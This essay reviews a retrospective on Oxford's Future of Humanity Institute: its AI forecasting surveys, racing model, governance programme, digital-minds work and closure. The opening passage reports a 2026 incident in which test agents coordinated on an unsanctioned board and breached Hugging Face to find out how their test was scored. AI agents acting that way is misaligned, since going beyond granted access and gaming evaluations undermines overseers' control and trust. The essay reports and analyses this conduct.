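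In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler grants that a system with unbounded goals would seek resources and self-preservation, but holds that bounded tasks don't produce such aims. An incident in July 2026 counts against this. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

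Although the test was a limited task, the agents worked together to get access and information that nobody had granted them. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. It falls far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, but it shows that limiting the task isn't enough to prevent the behaviour.

### When did experts expect human-level AI?

Sandberg writes that FHI "pioneered" systematic surveys of experts on the future of AI. "Revived" would be more accurate, because the British AI researcher Donald Michie had polled 67 computer scientists in 1972. FHI began with a small survey at its 2011 conference. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, publishing the full results in 2018. Sandberg cites a 2023 survey as a follow-up, but Grace ran that one with different colleagues and it was not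 an FHI survey.

| Survey | Replies | What the AI would have to do | Date by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 invited | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 invited | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |

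Müller and Bostrom's date is the median answer, and the other two come from combining the respondents' forecasts. None of the three dates is a consensus. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 of the 170 replies came from people attending conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were not a neutral sample. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, only 29 replied, and their median answer was 2050.

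The wording of the question also made a large difference. In 2016, respondents asked when machines could do every *task* gave a combined date of 2061, but those asked when machines could do every *occupation* gave 2138. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Sandberg rightly writes that there is good reason to doubt such forecasts. He is less accurate when he says that the follow-ups found "increasingly shorter timelines". A 2022 survey gave 2060, almost the same as in 2016, and nearly all of the change came the following year.

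Forecasts from late 2026 give much shorter timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project (November 2026), says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

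These forecasts come from a few specialists, not a survey, and Legg's milestone is lower than the one in Grace's question. But the AI Futures Project's milestone, beating experts at virtually everything, is close to Grace's, and its date is about two decades earlier than the 2023 figure. If the new forecasts are even roughly right, the experts FHI surveyed predicted dates that were far too late, and FHI's early decision to take advanced AI seriously holds up better than the forecasts it collected.

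### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models competition between AI developers and is FHI's best-known theoretical work on AI governance. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

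A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the teams are. If the teams didn't mind losing to one another, they would all choose full safety, but the more they mind, the more risk each will take to win.

Suppose there are two teams, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Solving the model gives these average chances of disaster:

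| What each team knows | Maximum capability 1 | Maximum capability 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 8% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 23% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team can abandon safety and reach a score equal to its capability. The leader's safety level therefore can't exceed its lead if it is to win. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so safety averages 0.33 and the risk is 67%.

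In the right-hand column, where differences in capability are large compared with anything a team could gain by cutting safety, learning about a rival can do harm. A strong team that knows only its own capability expects to win and stays careful. If it learns that its rival is just behind, it cuts safety to keep its lead. In the left-hand column, the harm occurs once each team knows its own strength, and learning the rival's as well makes no difference to the average.

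Adding teams also raises the risk, from 50% to 80% with five equally ignorant teams and a maximum of 1. The model can't estimate the danger of any real race, because it assumes a single race, a single prize, and no regulators or customers who would punish a careless team. But it supports Sandberg's careful statement that such a race "might" favour haste over prudence, and gives a reason to want fewer and less hostile competitors.

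### The governance programme

The political scientist Allan Dafoe came to FHI in 2017 to start its Governance of AI Program. Sandberg writes that the field gained "a name, a plan, and a home" that year, but his own footnote dates the plan, Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, to 2018. Dafoe divided the subject into three areas: how the technology is likely to develop, how governments and companies will compete over it, and what good institutions for governing it would look like. The program's researchers also studied China's AI capabilities and the failed 1946 attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control.

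*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford, considers how people might use AI to attack computer systems, to cause physical harm, for example with drones, and to manipulate politics through surveillance and fake media. It argues that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and allow new ones, and urges researchers to think about misuse before publishing. The paper holds up well as a list of dangers. It was only partly FHI's work, since its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and OpenAI.

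The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by an AI company to give away a set share of its profits for the general good if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. A company gives up little by making the promise, because such profits are unlikely, but a company that did earn them might be so powerful that it would be hard to hold to its promise. Sandberg calls the proposal influential but names no company that has adopted it.

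The programme became FHI's largest team before it left Oxford in 2021, partly to escape the Faculty's restrictions. It is now an independent nonprofit called GovAI. Sandberg considers it one of the field's leading institutions, and Thorstad, a critic of the arguments behind much of this work, names it among the organisations devoting significant resources to existential risk from AI. Its survival is good evidence that FHI could start something that lasts, but weaker evidence of outside demand, since Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder, has also supported GovAI. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind.

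### Who did the technical work, and where they went

Much of the technical research that Sandberg lists was also done with other organizations. *Corrigibility* (2015), on how to build an AI that doesn't resist correction or shutdown, was written by Armstrong, who was at FHI, and three researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote a 2016 paper on safely interrupting AI agents. The 2016 expert survey lists Yale and AI Impacts, a separate research project, as well as FHI.

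Ough credits FHI for its people as well as its papers. He writes that Jan Leike helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output, "after a period at FHI". But when the main paper on the method appeared in 2017, Leike was at DeepMind and the paper's first author, Paul Christiano, was at OpenAI, so FHI can claim to have employed a talented researcher early but not to have invented the method. It has a better claim to TruthfulQA (2021), a test of whether AI models repeat common falsehoods, because Owain Evans led that work from Oxford, though one of his two co-authors worked at OpenAI. Ough reports that major developers still used the test in 2024.

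Leike went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. Others went into government. Jade Leung, an early member of Dafoe's team, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Jason Matheny, whom Sandberg counts as an alumnus, ran the US intelligence agencies' research funder and later worked in the White House. These careers show that FHI picked and attracted able people, but it is unclear how much FHI changed what they later did.

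### What the 47% figure measured

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs are at risk from automation came out of a sister programme that Bostrom directed at the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg calls it "widely cited (and misunderstood)" but doesn't explain the misunderstanding.

Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using nine features of each job, such as the need for persuasion, originality or manual dexterity, and applied it to 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of US workers in occupations to which the model gave at least a 70% chance of being automatable, "perhaps over some unspecified number of years". The figure estimates what would be technically possible and doesn't account for costs, laws or new kinds of work, so it isn't a forecast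 that 47% of workers will lose their jobs.

The method also treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same job. In 2016, Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks individual workers do and put only 9% of US jobs at high risk. Frey and Osborne's number is therefore best read as a ranking of occupations by what people in 2013 thought machines could do. That view is out of date. They treated originality as an obstacle to automation, but computers now write, draw and prove theorems.

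### Digital minds

In its last years FHI turned to whether AI systems could matter morally in their own right, and Robert Long led a programme on the subject. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2021 that some digital minds might be "super-beneficiaries", able to get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. If so, a simple rule of doing the most good could require people to give these minds nearly everything.

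*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Long and 17 others, is the most substantial result. The group drew 14 "indicator properties" to look for in an AI system from several scientific theories of consciousness. According to one theory, a mind is conscious when many specialised processes share information through a common workspace, so the researchers checked whether an AI had anything similar. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. All of this assumes, as a working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware, and anyone who rejects that assumption has no reason to rely on the checklist.

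Butlin was at FHI, but Long had already moved to the Center for AI Safety, and most of the other authors had no tie to the institute. The work has continued without FHI. Long co-founded Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the welfare of AI systems, and in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) he, the philosopher Jeff Sebo and others argued that companies should start preparing for the possibility that some systems will soon deserve moral concern. Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they have any moral status.

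## Why the institute closed, and the report's advice on starting another

### The report's explanation

Sandberg blames the closure mainly on the Faculty, whose rigid rules and slow decisions, he writes, gradually suffocated an institute used to moving fast. He gives the example of a small grant that took 308 emails to get into FHI's account at the Faculty, even though the funder and the university had already approved it. An FHI administrator jokingly made this amount of work a unit called "the Oxford".

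In 2020 the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring and from raising money. FHI still had much of its £13.3m grant from 2018, but it was running out of people as lead researchers and many junior ones left. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the contracts of those who remained, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

FHI's policy of hiring people for two or three years at a time made the freeze more damaging. Even a three-year contract signed just before a freeze in late 2020 would run out by late 2023, so the Faculty could empty the institute without dismissing anyone. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg admits that short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". The freeze did ease occasionally through negotiation, according to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter that expands his magazine article.

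Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly to blame for its closure. He writes that it "did not invest enough in university politics" and several times made "serious missteps" because its staff misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take a message. It also kept the informal structure of a small group for too long. He gives no example of a badly judged message, so readers can't tell how serious the missteps were.

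### What Oxford and former staff say

Oxford has said very little about the closure. In a statement printed by the Oxford Times, a spokesperson said that the university regularly considers "the best structures" for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The statement in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* calls the decision "difficult" and thanks the researchers. Neither statement gives a reason. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him.

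The Faculty's side is available only through other people's accounts. According to Ough's magazine article, the university criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. He adds that FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly bill. Each incident is minor, but enough of them would make an administrator wary.

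The Faculty and FHI also disagreed about what good work looked like. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By then FHI had outgrown the Faculty, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. Several of them told Ough that relations worsened after a new Faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment.

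Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped manage FHI in its earlier years and later ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, puts more of the blame on Bostrom. In an online discussion after the closure, he wrote that Bostrom's poor handling of the Faculty was probably the largest single cause. He thought Oxford's administration was bad and had at times behaved very badly, but not much worse than one should expect from such a large, old institution. He added that Bostrom had chosen to work there and had benefited from Oxford's name. He compared the later relationship to a failing marriage, in which each side sees everything the other does in the worst light, but he was sure it could still have been repaired while he was at FHI.

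Carrick Flynn, who also dealt with the Faculty on FHI's behalf, said he divided the blame differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh, but urged others to take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously. He compared the job to standing between a belt grinder and a bigger belt grinder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and never worked at FHI, argued that Bostrom's refusal to compromise had protected the research, and that institutes which give in to such pressure become hollow.

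Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that intellectual independence and administrative cooperation had overlapped very little. He seems to be right about most of the known quarrels, because filling in a risk assessment doesn't require changing a research agenda. Hiring is the exception. Sandberg writes that senior appointments from disciplines other than philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange", and this affected what FHI could study.

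The best evidence of bad management is a letter that Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, wrote to Bostrom in August 2021, before anyone knew that FHI would close. He explained his resignation in it and shared it with staff and some allies. Ough, who has read the letter, says that Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. Cotton-Barratt also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the relationship with Oxford, and that FHI had suffered for it. The letter reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom called it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

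A researcher who worked at FHI from October 2021 to January 2023 gave a similar account. His only contact with Bostrom was one group call and an email thread or two, although their offices were about twenty feet apart. When his line manager left in mid-2022, he didn't get a new one.

The most serious charge against Oxford concerns COVID-19. Jan Kulveit had led a successful FHI forecasting project during the first wave, and he wanted to extend it to medium-range global forecasts that could warn of a second. Ough reports that a philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because the money was for outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. Nobody can say whether better forecasts would have changed any government's decisions, but a university that can't take money for urgent work during a pandemic is poorly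 suited to host people who study emergencies.

### What the report leaves out

Sandberg doesn't mention Cotton-Barratt's letter in his account of the final years or his list of lessons. He says that the forecasting project reached 10,000 users a day, but not that its expansion failed, although that failure would have supported his case against the bureaucracy. He also leaves out two scandals.

The first involved Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who backed the effective altruism movement. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022, FHI staff were among the many people travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried and his allies planned to give large sums to projects meant to improve the long-term future. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November (Ough writes October), and the fraud damaged the reputation of everyone associated with him. Ough describes visits and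 high hopes but mentions no grant from Bankman-Fried to FHI.

The second scandal concerned an email that Bostrom sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He wrote, in cruder words, that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and that he thought this was true. He also used a racial slur to show how most people would hear that statement. On 9 January 2023, after learning that the critic Émile Torres was likely to publish the email, Bostrom published it himself with an apology.

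Bostrom wrote that he "completely" repudiated the "disgusting" email. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrients and health care for differences in social outcomes, including some differences in cognitive capacity. But he didn't say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, saying the question was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member told Ough it was "insensitive".

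The university suspended Bostrom during an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. When his colleagues asked about FHI's future, the university wouldn't discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Sandberg does not mention in his report that FHI had no working director for part of its last full year.

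### Testing the explanations against the dates

Cherwell's article on the closure recounts the two scandals, which look like obvious causes. The order of events shows how far they can explain the closure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | A new Faculty chair arrives |
| 2019 | FHI staff list a hiring freeze among the threats to the institute |
| 2020 | The Faculty freezes hiring and fundraising |
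| August 2021 | Cotton-Barratt resigns |
| Early 2022 | The Faculty reviews FHI |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses |
| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes the 1996 email |
| August 2023 | The university's investigation ends in his favour |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty decides not to renew contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

The freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and the email became public, so neither scandal can explain it. A person Oxford had consulted about FHI's position before the email affair described relations as "already highly dysfunctional" in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a forum thread about the closure.

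Either scandal could have influenced the decision not to renew contracts. Bostrom told Ough that he asked the university whether the email had played any part, and that it said no. Oxford hasn't disputed his account, but he is the only source for the denial, and a university might prefer to give that answer whatever its reasons. At the least, the suspension left FHI without its director when it most needed someone to argue for it, and the scandals gave potential defenders a reason to keep quiet.

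Another commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday* sympathised with Oxford, saying that FHI's research had begun to look like activism, and cited FHI's proposal for a national biosecurity institute. This is a weak explanation for the closure because, as a reply pointed out, academics routinely publish policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial.

The most likely cause of the closure is a long administrative quarrel, for which both sides were responsible and which was serious by 2020. Nobody at the Faculty has publicly explained why it chose that year to act. FHI's staff had looked for ways out. Ough says they discussed appointing a chief executive to manage the institute under Bostrom's research leadership, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics department or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded. Staff were reluctant to give up the connection with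 Oxford, and they suspected the Faculty of sabotaging the move to physics. GovAI left the university in 2021 and survived.

### The advice

Sandberg ends with advice for anyone who wants to start another FHI. The advice draws on a single institute, so it can't show which habits produced the good work. A colleague he quotes doubts that any template exists, and thinks an administrator who copied the structure without the right people and culture would achieve nothing.

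Sandberg's first recommendation is to put able people and their research ahead of structure, plans and hierarchy. FHI's record of finding talented people early supports this. Cotton-Barratt's letter counts against it, and Sandberg concedes that the approach sometimes backfired and that an organisation needs more structure as it grows.

FHI didn't have enough structure, and its administrators overworked to make up for it. In Sandberg's report, Bostrom praises the "heroic efforts" of FHI's administrative staff, including Tanya Singh's workdays of 21 or 22 hours for weeks on end. Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that FHI praised people for overworking instead of fixing the problems that made them do it. When Singh left in June 2022, the Faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours.

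Tolerating eccentrics is easier to defend, because FHI took up subjects that other academics mocked and that a more conventional group might have dropped. Sandberg recommends a "protective bubble" to keep university bureaucracy away from such people, but warns founders not to ignore institutional politics. Someone therefore has to deal with the university for everyone else, and according to all the accounts Ough gathered, Bostrom spent little time on this. A group of eccentrics also may not argue enough. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg suspects that FHI's members came to share a view of the world that needed "more constant challenge".

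The advice on contracts is the most doubtful. Sandberg recommends renewable contracts of two or three years, because Oxford makes it almost impossible to fire anyone and short contracts let an institute take a chance on unusual candidates. He estimates that "maybe about 30%" of FHI's hires were offered an extension, so at most about that share stayed beyond their first two or three years. He doesn't say whether the figure includes the research scholars, whose two-year posts were meant to be temporary.

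Such a policy needs constant recruitment. If every contract, including a renewed one, has a 30% chance of leading to another, the average stay is about three to four years. An institute with 40 staff, FHI's peak, then needs 9 to 14 new people a year to stay the same size. FHI's real turnover was probably lower, since Sandberg, Toby Ord and Eric Drexler all stayed to the end. But each appointment had to go through the administration that FHI found slow, so the policy added to the work the two sides were quarrelling over. It also left FHI very vulnerable to a hiring freeze.

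The philosopher Richard Chappell raised another objection when the report came out. He accepted short contracts as a trial for untested junior researchers, but pointed out that they also put off mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never give up a permanent post for a temporary one. Sandberg sees filtering out "careerists" as an advantage of short contracts, but Chappell answered that people who won't risk their careers aren't necessarily careerists in that sense. An institute outside a university could dismiss people who don't fit, so it could offer permanent jobs after a trial period and wouldn't need FHI's rule.

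FHI also held very few planning meetings. This left more time for research, and in the old offices people could follow one another's work on large shared whiteboards. This suited a small group in one building, but not 40 people, and even less a staff working from home. One staff member told Ough that in 2019 staff listed threats to FHI in a shared document and voted on them. Many predicted administrative trouble. One warned that too much of FHI's work would stay in private documents, and the list itself seems to have stayed private. A planning meeting could have turned the list into a decision to leave while FHI was still strong. Bostrom told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

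Sandberg recommends long-term funding with few restrictions over large sums. FHI's early years of chasing grants support this advice, and so does the unspent grant, since a large sum is of little use to an institute that can't hire. But a long-term, unrestricted grant would have been just as hard to spend during the hiring freeze. Founders who want to work inside a university should therefore agree in writing, before the money arrives, on who makes hiring decisions and how quickly. This isn't on Sandberg's list, but his account of the final years points to it.

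### The institute that stayed on better terms

FHI can be compared with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which belonged to the same Faculty, shared FHI's last building, and also studied how to do the most good, including for future generations. The two institutes had some of the same funders. Open Philanthropy gave GPI two grants totalling £2.4m for operating costs. It paid them through Oxford and an outside charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation, so some of the money may not have had to pass through the Faculty's accounts.

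The researcher who left FHI in January 2023 says that GPI kept hiring after FHI had to stop, which counts against the suggestion that FHI was just subject to a general hiring freeze during the pandemic. Ough calls GPI "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". GPI published many papers in leading philosophy and economics journals, which supports his description, and the Faculty knew how to value that kind of work.

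The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which Ough's article and book both cite as an institute that survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, has since closed. It was founded in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, only 15 months after FHI. It lasted seven years, compared with FHI's 19. GPI's own history gives no reason for the closure. GPI's example shows that an institute of this kind could work with the Faculty for several years, but not that good relations would have kept FHI open indefinitely.

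### What former members have built since

Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which was registered as a company in August 2023, before the Faculty decided not to renew FHI's contracts. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI. Ough reports that Ord and another former FHI researcher, Fin Moorhouse, had joined Forethought by 2025. Forethought is a nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and has no tie to the university. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm and hopes it will become something like FHI for northern Europe.

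Oxford remained interested in the subject. Within four months of the closure, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, with entirely new staff and more attention to classical philosophy.

The successor closest to FHI is Technology, Computation and Superintelligence, an interdisciplinary programme on the development and consequences of AI. It is in the physics department, where staff had once hoped to move the whole institute. The physicist Shivaji Sondhi directs it, Sandberg leads its research, and Bostrom and Ord are affiliates. It held 14 discussions between February and October 2026, on subjects such as the economics of AI, biological design and AI systems that improve themselves, and it offers briefings to decision makers. So far it resembles FHI's seminars more than FHI itself, because its main activity is small-group discussion and it doesn't list a large research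 staff.
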